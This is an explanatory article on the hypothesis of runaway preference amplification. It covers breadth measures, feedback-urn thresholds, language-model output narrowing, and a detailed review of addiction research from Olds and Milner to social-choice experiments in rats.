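# Runaway preference amplification: what keeps an agent's values broad, and what happens when optimization removes it

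## What it means for preferences to narrow, and what opposes it

Runaway preference amplification is a hypothetical process in which an agent's preferences grow stronger each time the agent acts on them, until one preference crowds out nearly all the others. The agent may be a person, an animal, a recommendation algorithm or a language model. In a mild form, a diner who slightly prefers one dish keeps ordering it, and after a few years hardly considers the rest of the menu. In ordinary life, this narrowing stops long before one preference takes over, because people get full, run out of money, eat with friends who want something else, and move to other towns. The hypothesis is that checks like these are a large part of what keeps values broad, and that if optimization removes them, values narrow without limit.

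Runaway preference amplification is a hypothesis in alignment theory (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), not an established law. It has no single founding paper, and some of its parts have far more evidence than others. The geneticist R. A. Fisher had described a precedent in biology by 1930. In a passage quoted in Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection*, he explains how a female preference for ornament and the male ornament itself advance together, faster and faster, until natural selection against the most ornamented males stops both.

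The best-tested claim is that acting on a preference strengthens it, at least in people. In the classic experiment, participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the choice might only reveal a liking that the first rating had missed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 later studies designed to rule out that explanation, with 2,191 participants in total, and still found an average shift of 0.40 standard deviations. The effect is modest and may not extend to every kind of decision. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment that found no support for it in choices under risk.

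A small effect can compound, though. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, simulated an agent that chose 10,000 times between two types of product, with no initial preference for either. After each choice, the agent adjusted its preferences to make that choice more likely next time. A few chance picks early on grew into a strong and lasting preference for one type. The simulation did not include boredom, a budget or disagreement from others, so the result shows what amplification can do when nothing opposes it. Hornsby and Love draw a parallel with a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a choice the more times they had already repeated it.

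### Choices, outputs and values

An agent's breadth is the number of different goals, options or kinds of output that carry real weight for it, and narrowing is a fall in breadth. An agent can narrow in its choices (what it picks from the options on offer), its outputs (what it produces, such as a cook's dishes or a model's answers) or its values (what it cares about when it judges how things turn out). Supermarket records, for example, show what people bought, which is not quite the same as what they care about. The runaway hypothesis is about values, but nearly all the evidence is about choices and outputs.

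The gap matters because different values can produce the same behaviour. A man who eats porridge every morning may love porridge, or he may be poor or half asleep. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that behaviour alone never determines which combination of goals and planning method produced it, and that favouring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. An observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and these can't be learned from watching the behaviour. Some preferences never show up in choices at all, such as a preference for winning one lottery prize rather than another (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

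A model's answers can be misleadingly narrow when it can still find the alternatives. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four language models logic puzzles with several correct solutions and put each puzzle to each model 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, a model's favourite took 58–72% of its valid answers, whereas choosing evenly among the six would have given the most frequent answer about 26%. When Hou and Tang added clues that left only one solution, the models found it 95–100% of the time on average, however rarely they had given it before. When they left an earlier answer in the conversation with one model, it repeated that answer more often, by 15 to 33 percentage points, but its success at finding the others when given clues changed by less than one point. Repetition therefore amplified a default without destroying the alternatives, so this narrowing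 of outputs is very little evidence about values.

Studying choices brings a different difficulty, because the results depend on how the researcher asks. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked. The models favoured the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The researchers sensibly use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked values in the abstract with the ranking implied by their choices in written dilemmas. The two rankings agreed better when the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions; for one large model the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about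 0.7. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so often enough that the agreement fell to around zero or below. A forced choice can make a weak leaning look like a firm ranking, and a study of narrowing that relies on forced choices has the same problem.

### Measuring breadth

Counting options is a poor measure of breadth, since an option that an agent takes once a year counts as much as one it takes every day. A better measure weights each option by its share. If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number of options is

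exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the next pick is. Its exponential is the effective number of options. If someone divides free evenings between three hobbies in shares of 50, 30 and 20%, the entropy is 1.03 and the effective number is about 2.8. If the shares are 90, 7 and 3%, the entropy is 0.39 and the effective number is about 1.5, even though the person still has three hobbies. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains the effective number as the number of types in an imaginary collection with the same diversity but equal shares.

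Other formulas exist, and figures from different formulas can't be compared directly. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) places the exponential of entropy in a family called the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give rare options. Hou and Tang used another member of the family, one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It gives rare options less weight, and yields 2.6 and 1.2 for the same two sets of hobbies. None of these formulas accounts for how different the options are from one another, so chess, draughts and Go in equal shares score three, as do chess, gardening and choral singing.

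A fall in the effective number is often a good thing, and does harm only where the lost alternatives were worth keeping. An apprentice carpenter stops using joints that fail, and a person who outgrows a taste for cruelty has fewer values but better ones. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models by sorting requests according to what kind of variety would help. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, which a model should give every time, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A model that answers every request for a joke with a knock-knock joke has lost variety that its users wanted.

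### When a lead feeds itself

Whether amplification runs away depends on how strongly past choices pull on the next one, and a simple model shows where the line falls. Picture an urn with a red ball for every time the agent chose red and a blue ball for every time it chose blue. Each new choice adds a ball. In the original version, which *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) traces to Eggenberger and Pólya in 1923, the chance of choosing a colour is proportional to its number of balls. The general version makes the chance proportional to (past choices)^g, where g sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose red leads by 60 choices to 40:

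| g | Red's chance of the next choice | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | equal shares |
| 1 | 60% | a lasting split that chance decides |
| 2 | 69% | one colour takes everything |

The long-run results depend on how red's chance of being chosen next compares with its share of past choices. When red makes up 60% of past choices, its chance at g = 0.5 is only 55%, so its lead shrinks until the colours are level. At g = 1 its chance is 60%, which on average preserves whatever split the early draws produced. At g = 2 its chance is 69%, so its lead grows, which raises its chance further. Choosing red makes red more likely next time in all three cases, but this amplification is runaway only when g is above 1.

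Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* sketches a proof that above the threshold, one option eventually receives every new choice. Each colour has its own clock, and a colour with n balls waits an average of 1/n^g for the next one. When g is above 1, these waits shrink so fast that their total is finite, so a colour would collect infinitely many balls in a finite time. One colour reaches that point before the other, which is left with the finite number of balls it had by then.

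This can take a very long time. Oliveira shows that the probability of the losing colour still holding a sizeable share after n choices falls roughly as n^(1−g). At g = 2, ten times as many choices cut that probability to a tenth, but at g = 1.1 they cut it by only about a fifth. An established lead tends to last, though. Once the urn holds many balls, a colour with 52% of them will very probably never drop back to 51%. A system past the threshold can therefore look balanced for most of the time anyone watches it, and a short experiment that finds no takeover does not rule one out later.

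Models of groups can have similar thresholds. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled a language model and its users learning from each other's beliefs, with each side mistaking the other for an independent source. If the number of users times the model's trust in each user times each user's trust in the model exceeds 1, the group is certain to miss the truth. In simulations, it settled confidently on a false belief. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 on both sides are enough. The hypothesis concerns beliefs in a population, not the values of a single agent, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how the loop interacts with opposing forces such as fact-checking.

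### Five restoring forces

A restoring force is anything that resists a preference more strongly as that preference grows relative to the others. A fixed obstacle doesn't qualify, because its resistance stays the same however far ahead one preference gets. For example, a tax that doubles the price of every hobby leaves the favourite just as far ahead. Five kinds of restoring force come up repeatedly.

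1. Satiation is the fall in the value of more of something as one gets more of it. The fourth slice of pizza is worth less than the first, and bodily states such as blood sugar track the appetite.
2. Competing goals push back when they draw on one limited budget. An extra hour of guitar practice comes out of sleep, and the less sleep remains, the more each lost hour hurts.
3. Correction comes from other people or from evidence. Friends complain when someone talks about nothing but cycling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a humbler case: a shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities may well drop the preference on ceasing to believe that it does.
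4. Fresh variety arrives from outside, without the agent having selected it. A radio station plays songs that a listener's own playlist never would.
5. An anchor is a fixed reference that a system pays a price for leaving. An unaccompanied choir drifts flat, and the further it drifts, the worse the clash when the pianist gives the note. In AI training the usual anchor is an earlier version of the model, and a "KL penalty" charges the new version for moving its output probabilities away from the old ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of methods for training models on human preferences, lists weak regularization (too little of this kind of restraint) as the cause of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers, and a stronger KL penalty as the remedy.

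Such a force prevents narrowing only if it is strong enough. In the urn with g = 2, we can add boredom, which shrinks each colour's pull as its past choices increase. If boredom divides the pull by (past choices)^1.5, the net exponent is 0.5 and the colours even out. If it divides the pull by only (past choices)^0.5, the net exponent is 1.5 and one colour still wins, a little later.

Fresh variety works differently. If g stays at 2 but a fraction e of all choices comes from outside, split evenly between red and blue, the leader's share x settles where it stops changing, at x = (1−e)·x²/(x² + (1−x)²) + e/2. For e up to one half, the solution is x = (1 + √(1−2e))/2. With 10% of choices from outside, the leader ends up with about 95%, and with 30% it gets about 82%. Any outside variety prevents a complete takeover, but the lead disappears only when outside choices reach 50%.

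Some of these forces can also promote narrowing. Other people correct an obsession unless they share it, in which case they reinforce it, as members of a cycling club do with cycling. An agent that is good at getting what it wants can also weaken the forces one by one. It can acquire enough wealth to loosen its budget, replace its critics with agreeable company, and tune its feed to exclude songs it didn't ask for. The agent need not intend to narrow its preferences, since each step gets it more of what it already prefers. But if constraints carry part of an agent's values, as one argument in alignment theory has it, each step also changes what the agent wants.

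## Addiction research, 1954 to 2010: a reward signal that learning cannot cancel

Satiation was the first restoring force that experimenters bypassed. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported that rats would press a lever over and over just to receive a brief electric current in the brain. They discovered this by accident. In Olds's account, which HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints, an electrode missed its target, and the rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the current.

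Olds and Milner put electrodes at various sites in the brains of 15 rats. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats had three hours in which the lever switched on the current, then 30 minutes in which it did nothing. Olds and Milner counted the 30-second intervals in which a rat responded at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that the four rats with electrodes in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, responded in 75–92% of intervals with the current on and 6–21% with it off. At some other sites the current made little difference, and at a few the rats avoided it.

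Electrodes further back, in the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and sex), had stronger effects. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded rates of around 5,000 presses an hour, whereas a rat that got no reward soon settled at about five or fewer. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, then carried on at the same rate. Well-fed rats endured more painful foot shocks to reach the lever than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to reach a meal. Olds also baited both arms of a T-shaped maze with mash and stimulated a hungry rat's brain halfway down one arm. The rat stopped there every time and never reached the food.

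Whether the rats became satiated depended on where the electrode was. If a rat with a septal electrode pressed the lever 1,000 times in a one-hour session, it pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes kept pressing for as long as they physically could, with no sign of satiation.

This is good evidence of missing satiation but poor evidence of preference amplification. The hypothalamic rats pressed at a high rate almost from the first minutes, and Olds found the same rate day after day for months. The preference was very strong but didn't visibly grow, though a rat already pressing more than once a second has little room to show growth. The preference also depended on the current. When Olds switched it off for the first rat he tested with a lever, the animal pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

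*Is a Sweetened Water Solution More Reinforcing than Cocaine?* (Oxford University Press) describes a 1978 experiment by Aigner and Balster in which rhesus monkeys chose about every 15 minutes between an infusion of cocaine and a little food, their only food. They mostly chose cocaine, and lost up to 10% of their body weight in eight days. In *Toxicity Associated with Long-Term Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine Self-Administration in the Rat*, Bozarth and Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to either cocaine or heroin for 30 days. Of the rats on cocaine, 90% died, some after losing almost half their weight. Of those on heroin, 36% died, and the heroin rats kept their weight and continued grooming for the first two weeks.

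Most animals in this literature lived alone in a bare chamber, with one lever and little else to do. They therefore lacked competing goals and fresh variety even before they received the drug, and later experiments that restored alternatives got very different results. Even Aigner and Balster's monkeys had only one alternative to the drug. The studies show that some rewards can override hunger, but not how much of the narrowing of choices was due to the reward and how much to the empty cage.

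### Prediction error

Explaining how a drug could make a preference grow requires an account of how the brain learns what things are worth. The leading account comes from recordings that the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and others made from the 1980s onwards. When a monkey gets an unexpected drop of juice, its dopamine neurons fire a short burst. If a light always comes on before the juice, the neurons gradually come to fire this burst at the light instead of the juice. If the light comes on and no juice follows, their firing briefly drops below its usual rate. Dopamine tracks the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, which researchers call the reward prediction error.

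In its simplest form, the theory needs two lines:

error = reward − expected value

new expected value = old expected value + learning rate × error

Suppose a reward is worth 1, the animal initially expects nothing, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first reward produces an error of 1 and raises the expected value to 0.1. The expected value reaches 0.65 after ten rewards and 0.99 after fifty, when almost no error is left to learn from. If the expected value exceeds 1, the error becomes negative and lowers it. Prediction error is therefore a restoring force, because each new reward adds less as the learned value rises.

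A procedure called blocking tests whether learning depends on this error. Researchers first teach an animal that cue A predicts a reward, then present A together with a new cue, B, before the same reward. Since A already fully predicts the reward, there is no error, and the animal learns little or nothing about B. In *Dopamine Responses Comply with Basic Assumptions of Formal Learning Theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) ran this test on monkeys while recording from their dopamine neurons. The monkeys learned little about the blocked cue, and their dopamine neurons barely responded to it.

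### Redish's model of a drug that learning can't catch up with

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expected it. A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, built a theory of addiction on this fact in 2004. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, kept the standard learning rule but added a dopamine surge, D, that expectation cannot cancel. For a single step, his error becomes the larger of two numbers:

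error = max(reward − expected value + D, D)

The error can never fall below D, so the drug always seems better than expected, however much the animal has come to expect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and D at 0.2, the drug's learned value rises by at least 0.02 on every trial for ever, which comes to at least 10 over 500 trials. Suppose that food and the drug would both be worth 1 without the surge:

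| Times received | Learned value of food | Learned value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 10.66 |

The two are hard to tell apart at first, which fits how many people use a drug for some time before they become addicted. Redish's own simulations used a much smaller surge, 0.025 against an ordinary reward of 1. Early on, the ordinary reward drives drug use, and the surge takes over only after many repetitions.

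In the model, the agent chooses options in proportion to their learned values. After 500 doses it would pick the drug over food about 91% of the time, and its effective number of options would have fallen from 2 to about 1.3. With more doses, the drug's share keeps rising towards 100%. In the urn with g = 1, a chance split between red and blue lasts because both colours can grow. Here food's value stops at 1 and only the drug's keeps growing, so quite weak feedback is enough for the drug to take over.

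A good enough alternative still makes the agent choose the drug less often. If the alternative were worth 3 rather than 1, the agent would pick the drug 78% of the time after 500 doses. Redish suggested that this might explain why treatment programmes that pay people with vouchers to stay off cocaine are only partly effective, and he predicted that they would help most early on. The model also reproduces the economic finding that raising the price of a drug cuts its use by less than the same rise cuts use of an ordinary reward.

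Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the learned value really grows without limit, because the body adapts to repeated doses. In the same paper, he ran another version of the model in which every dose weakens the effect of dopamine by 1%. In our example, the surges would then add a total of just under 2 to the drug's value, however many doses followed.

### The blocking test

Redish's theory predicts that blocking should fail with cocaine. If cocaine always produces a positive error, there is always something left to learn, so cue B should gain value even when cue A already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in rats in *Blocking of Conditioning to a Cocaine-Paired Stimulus*. Some rats learned to associate one cue with cocaine before the experimenters added a second cue, while a comparison group received both cues without that training. The second cue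 gained less influence over the behavior of the rats with the earlier training, so blocking did occur with cocaine, much as it does with food.

Blocking has another possible explanation, however. An animal may stop paying attention to a cue that gives it no new information, in which case the result would be weaker evidence about the error. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem with a different kind of test in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. They trained rats on two levers that each delivered a large dose of cocaine, then cut the dose on one. Under Redish's rule, even the smaller dose should have kept raising that lever's value. Instead, the rats' preference for it fell, which suggested that they could learn that a dose of cocaine was less than they had expected.

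Part of the theory has support. Redish cited an experiment in which Phillips and colleagues trained rats to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Dopamine then rose twice, once at the signal and again at the drug. With food, the second rise would have faded. So the surge seems to be real and persistent, but the rats' learning could still correct for it. The evidence in people is less clear, and the review *Disordered gambling* calls the human tests "equivocal".

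The same review raises the more basic objection that people also become addicted to gambling. A slot machine puts nothing into the bloodstream, so if addiction required a chemical surge that learning cannot cancel, compulsive gambling would need a separate explanation. By 2008 Redish himself had moved to a broader view. *A Unified Framework for Addiction*, which he wrote with Jensen and Johnson, lists ten ways decision-making can go wrong, and a dopamine signal that learning cannot cancel is only one of them. In his 2021 textbook chapter, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, he still called the definition of addiction elusive.

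### Wanting more without liking more

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, had proposed a rival account in 1993. They separated *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the pull it and its cues exert. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette on seeing a lighter, but doesn't much enjoy it, wants it more than they like it. In their theory, incentive sensitization, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive to the drug and its cues, sometimes for years. Wanting grows, while liking stays the same or falls.

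The separation of wanting from liking rests on experiments such as those Berridge and Robinson reported in 1998. Rats with almost no dopamine left would not seek out food and would starve without help, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. The evidence that wanting sensitizes in people is more mixed. Boileau and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Sensitization to Stimulants in Humans*, gave healthy men three doses of amphetamine and found a larger dopamine response to the drug two weeks later, and again after a year. Yet Volkow and colleagues had found in 1997 that people recovering from cocaine addiction released less dopamine than others when given a stimulant. Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitization shows up mainly where people expect the drug or see its cues, and a brain scanner is very unlike the places where people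 usually take drugs. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test.

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), Robinson and Berridge keep the theory's central claim and discuss whether it extends to gambling and other behavioural addictions, and whether addiction is ever truly compulsive. Holton and Berridge had taken a middle position on compulsion in *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (2014). They begin with an alcoholic, apparently quoted by William James, who says he would walk past a constantly firing cannon to get at a keg of rum. Holton and Berridge think that addictive cravings can be abnormally strong without turning people into automatons, and that people can sometimes resist them.

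If this account is right, a person's choices can narrow severely while their values stay much the same. Someone may choose heroin every day and still care more about their children, and even about quitting. Keramati and Gutkin (2012) built a learning model of this conflict in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*. The model has several levels of decision-making, from considered plans at the top to habits at the bottom, and each level learns partly from the one above. The drug distorts the signal passing down through the levels, so habits come to favour the drug even though its value at the top level stays low.

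### A baseline that moves

In *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (2001), George Koob and Michel Le Moal instead trace the growth to a gradual fall in the set point, the level of mood that the brain treats as normal. The brain opposes each dose, partly with its own stress chemicals, and so brings mood back to normal. This opposing reaction fades with time, but if doses come quickly it hasn't faded before the next one, so each dose starts from a slightly lower mood than the last. Over time, this lowers the set point, and the user takes the drug largely to feel as well as they used to feel without it.

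Ahmed and Koob (1998), in *Transition from Moderate to Excessive Drug Intake*, found that rats with access to cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake steady, while rats with six hours a day took more and more over the following weeks. In a 2002 follow-up, Ahmed and colleagues measured rats' general capacity for reward with electrodes like those Olds had used. As the six-hour rats took more cocaine, they would work only for a stronger current, as though rewards in general had lost some of their value.

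A person's choices can narrow in this way even if the drug never gains any value. If someone divides their time, in proportion to value, between a drug worth 2 and three hobbies worth 1 each, their effective number of options is 3.8. If the hobbies drop to 0.3 each and the drug stays at 2, the number falls to 2.6. The opposing reaction at first limits the drug's effect on mood, but later gives the user another reason to take the drug. This would make the process self-reinforcing without any error in learning.

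### Parkinson's patients who began to gamble

Researchers cannot ethically run experiments that make people addicted, but a treatment for Parkinson's disease came close to being one. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, and dopamine agonists, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, relieve its symptoms by activating dopamine receptors directly. In the early 2000s neurologists began to report that patients with no history of gambling had gambled away large sums after starting these drugs. Other patients shopped, ate or sought sex compulsively.

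Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, assessed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. Compulsive buying affected 5.7% of the whole sample and compulsive gambling 5.0%. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other risk factors, such as being younger, smoking or having relatives with gambling problems.

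Most of the patients in the 6.9% group were also being treated, with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. To test whether the disease itself was responsible, Weintraub and colleagues (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people. Roughly a fifth of each group reported some symptom of poor impulse control. That figure comes from a screening questionnaire with a lower threshold than the earlier study's diagnoses, so it can't be compared with the 17.1%. But the similarity between the two groups is good evidence that Parkinson's disease alone doesn't cause the problem.

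These cases fit Redish's model badly, because patients take their tablets at set times of day and so get no surge with each bet. A better explanation is that the medication weakens learning from losses. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, found that patients on dopamine medication learned well from good outcomes and poorly from bad ones, while patients off medication showed the opposite pattern. The likely reason is that a bad outcome causes a dip in dopamine, which the medication fills in.

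A small calculation shows how this could lead to gambling. Suppose a bet wins 1 unit 45% of the time and loses 1 unit otherwise, so its average return is −0.10. A gambler who learns equally from wins and losses will come to value it at about −0.10 and lose interest. If the gambler learns half as fast from losses, the learned value settles at about +0.24, and the bet looks attractive indefinitely. Weakening the correction therefore distorts the value by a fixed amount, whereas removing it altogether, as in Redish's model, makes the value grow without limit.

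Most patients also stop gambling when they stop taking the drug. In *Long-Term Follow-Up of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008) traced 15 affected patients more than two years later. All who had stopped the agonist or sharply reduced their dose reported full or partial recovery, and most no longer met the criteria for a disorder. The study was small and had no control group, but the recoveries suggest that the preference for gambling hadn't become self-sustaining.

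Some Parkinson's patients find it very hard to stop taking dopamine agonists. *Dopamine Agonist Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson Disease* (Rabinak and Nirenberg, 2010) reports on 26 patients who reduced their dose. Five of them developed anxiety, depression, pain and cravings for the agonist, and levodopa did not relieve these symptoms. All five already had an impulse control disorder when they started to cut down.

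## Addiction research, 1974 to 2026: what happens when alternatives are available

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to separate the effect of a drug from that of bare surroundings by giving animals and people something else to choose.

Around the same time, clinicians began to treat narrowing as a symptom in its own right. In 1976 the psychiatrists Griffith Edwards and Milton Gross described an "alcohol dependence syndrome", whose signs included a narrowing drinking repertoire. An ordinary drinker might have wine at a wedding, beer after a football match and nothing on a Monday. As dependence advances, the person drinks much the same amount every day, at work or on holiday, in company or alone. Another sign was putting drinking before family, work and health. *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* describes the syndrome as heavy drinking that responds less and less to outside circumstances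 or harmful consequences. Restoring forces such as a budget, a job and worried relatives may still be present, but they have lost much of their effect.

ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, keeps this idea. One of its three main features of dependence is that the substance takes increasing precedence over other interests, daily activities, responsibilities or health. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* quotes another common criterion, giving up important social, work or leisure activities because of substance use. These criteria are about choices more than values, so a man who leaves his choir because of his drinking meets the second one even if he badly misses the singing.

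### Soldiers who came home

American soldiers in Vietnam could buy cheap heroin that was pure enough to smoke. Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had returned to the United States in September 1971. According to *Beyond America's War on Drugs*, 45% of veterans in her research had used opium or heroin in Vietnam. About a fifth of the men told her they had been addicted there.

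Robins began publishing her results in 1974. Of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam, only about 5% became addicted again within ten months of coming home, and about 12% within three years. Nearly half of them took an opiate at least once after their return, so many of those who did not become addicted again still had access to the drug.

This is strong evidence that heroin addiction need not be permanent, but it's hard to tell which change of surroundings made the difference. The men left the fear and boredom of war and went back to families and jobs. Heroin at home was weaker, cost far more and usually required a needle. The army also tested their urine before they flew home, and made those who failed stay until they were off the drug. Robins's sample also differed from the patients who had shaped medical opinion about heroin. Clinics mostly see people who have tried to stop and failed,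 whereas she interviewed soldiers whether or not they had sought help.

### Rat Park

In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander, a psychologist at Simon Fraser University, tested whether rats' surroundings affect how much morphine they drink. He and his colleagues built Rat Park, an enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a standard laboratory cage, for 16 to 20 rats of both sexes. Other rats lived alone in standard cages. Both groups could drink plain water or a morphine solution, which the researchers sweetened because morphine is bitter. The caged rats drank far more morphine, in one phase about 19 times as much. In another experiment, the team gave rats only morphine solution to drink for 57 days and then moved them to Rat Park, where they mostly chose plain water.

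Later studies did not clearly reproduce the Rat Park result. In 1989, Bozarth, Murray and Wise found that isolation could affect how much heroin rats injected, but rats that lived in groups also learned to inject heroin and cocaine. In 1996, Bruce Petrie, a former student of Alexander's, reported that he had failed to find the same effect of housing, and suggested that the supplier's rats had changed genetically. Rat Park also supplied the morphine in sugar water, so isolated rats may have drunk more of it because they liked sweetness more, not because they wanted more morphine. And since the rats in the park had space, company, sex and play all at once, even a reliable difference would not have shown which of these mattered.

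### Sweet water or cocaine

A choice between two specific rewards is easier to interpret. *Making Animals Alcoholic* describes experiments from the 1950s in which researchers offered alcohol-drinking laboratory animals a sugar solution as well. The animals' alcohol intake fell sharply, which suggested that they had been drinking alcohol for its calories.

*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007) reports what rats chose when offered cocaine or saccharin, which has no calories. In the main experiment, 43 rats that had never taken cocaine chose between two levers eight times a day, with ten minutes between trials. One lever delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to saccharin-sweetened water. The rats sampled each reward twice before choosing. They had no preference on the first day but favoured saccharin by the second.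 Once their behaviour had settled, only one of the 43 preferred cocaine.

Lenoir and colleagues then varied the procedure with smaller groups of rats to see if they could reverse the preference:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to six times as much cocaine per dose | No change in the preference for saccharin |
| Saccharin delayed by up to 18 seconds | Saccharin chosen slightly less often, but still preferred |
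| Price of both rewards raised from two to eight presses | Stronger preference for saccharin |
| Rats had first learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other gave nothing | 2 of 24 still preferred cocaine |
| Rats had taken cocaine for six hours a day over about three weeks | None of 11 preferred cocaine |
| Rats took cocaine for an hour just before choosing | Saccharin still preferred |

The rats with six hours of daily access had more than tripled their cocaine intake over those weeks, which researchers usually take as a sign of addiction. Lenoir and colleagues argue that these rats' quick switch to saccharin is hard to reconcile with theories, including Redish's model, in which repeated doses raise the drug's value above that of other rewards. Rats also became more sensitive to cocaine's stimulant effect, as incentive sensitization predicts, but they kept choosing saccharin.

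The alternative did not make the rats' choices much broader, though. It mostly shifted them from cocaine to something less dangerous. The rats chose saccharin about 84% of the time, so their effective number of options was about 1.5 out of a possible 2. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that intense sweetness is itself an unnaturally strong stimulus that could lead to addiction.

One objection is that the saccharin arrived sooner. Rats could start drinking within two seconds of pressing the lever, while the first visible effect of cocaine took about 6.2 seconds, and animals heavily discount delayed rewards. The 18-second delay partly answers this, because the rats then tasted saccharin well after they would have felt the cocaine. But cocaine's effect also builds gradually, so matching its onset doesn't fully match the timing. Serge Ahmed, the senior researcher on the 2007 study, later gave this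 explanation much more weight. In *Pharmacokinetics trumps pharmacodynamics during cocaine choice* (2021), he and his colleagues argue that rats pass over cocaine largely because it acts slowly, not because it is a weak reward.

Requiring more work for the alternative can also reverse the preference. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), Cantin and colleagues kept cocaine at two presses and gradually raised the number required for sweet water, to as many as 16 times the number for cocaine, until the rats switched. They could estimate the relative value of the two rewards from the point at which a rat chose each equally often. If a rat does so when sweet water takes eight times as many presses, for example, it values sweet water about eight times as much as cocaine.

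The result may not apply to every species or every kind of food. Most monkeys in earlier experiments preferred large doses of cocaine to dry food, and all the monkeys in one study preferred the largest dose to a sugar pellet. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that a dry pellet may be a poorer reward than a sweet drink, but accept that primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats are. *Sugar addiction* reports that when sugar is the only reward available, animals appear less motivated to work for it than for cocaine or heroin. How hard an animal will work for a drug therefore does not reliably predict whether it will choose the drug over another reward.

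### Company as an alternative

Social contact is closer to what people with addictions stand to lose than saccharin is. In 2018 Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse reported experiments in which rats chose between a drug and time with another rat. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains that the rats first lived in pairs, and one of each pair later served as the social partner. The other learned to press one lever for time with the partner and another for an intravenous dose of methamphetamine or heroin. When they had to choose, the rats overwhelmingly chose the partner, regardless of sex, drug or dose.

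Venniro and colleagues also scored rats on how closely their behaviour matched psychiatric criteria for addiction, and found that even those with high scores chose company over the drug. Some rats went back to the drug when the researchers delayed social contact or paired it with a foot shock, but a rat's addiction score did not predict how readily it did so. Similarly, according to *What does a dollar mean to you?*, every rat chose a companion over cocaine every time, unless the contact came with a long delay or a punishment.

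Brief social contact can compete with a drug. *Differential Effects of Accumbens Core vs. Shell Lesions* describes an experiment in which rats had learned to prefer a compartment where they received cocaine. After four 15-minute meetings with another male in a different compartment, they preferred that compartment, although the cocaine training continued. Social contact may draw on the same reward circuitry that Olds's electrodes reached. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* (2026), rats worked to have researchers switch on the neurons that had been active when they met young rats.

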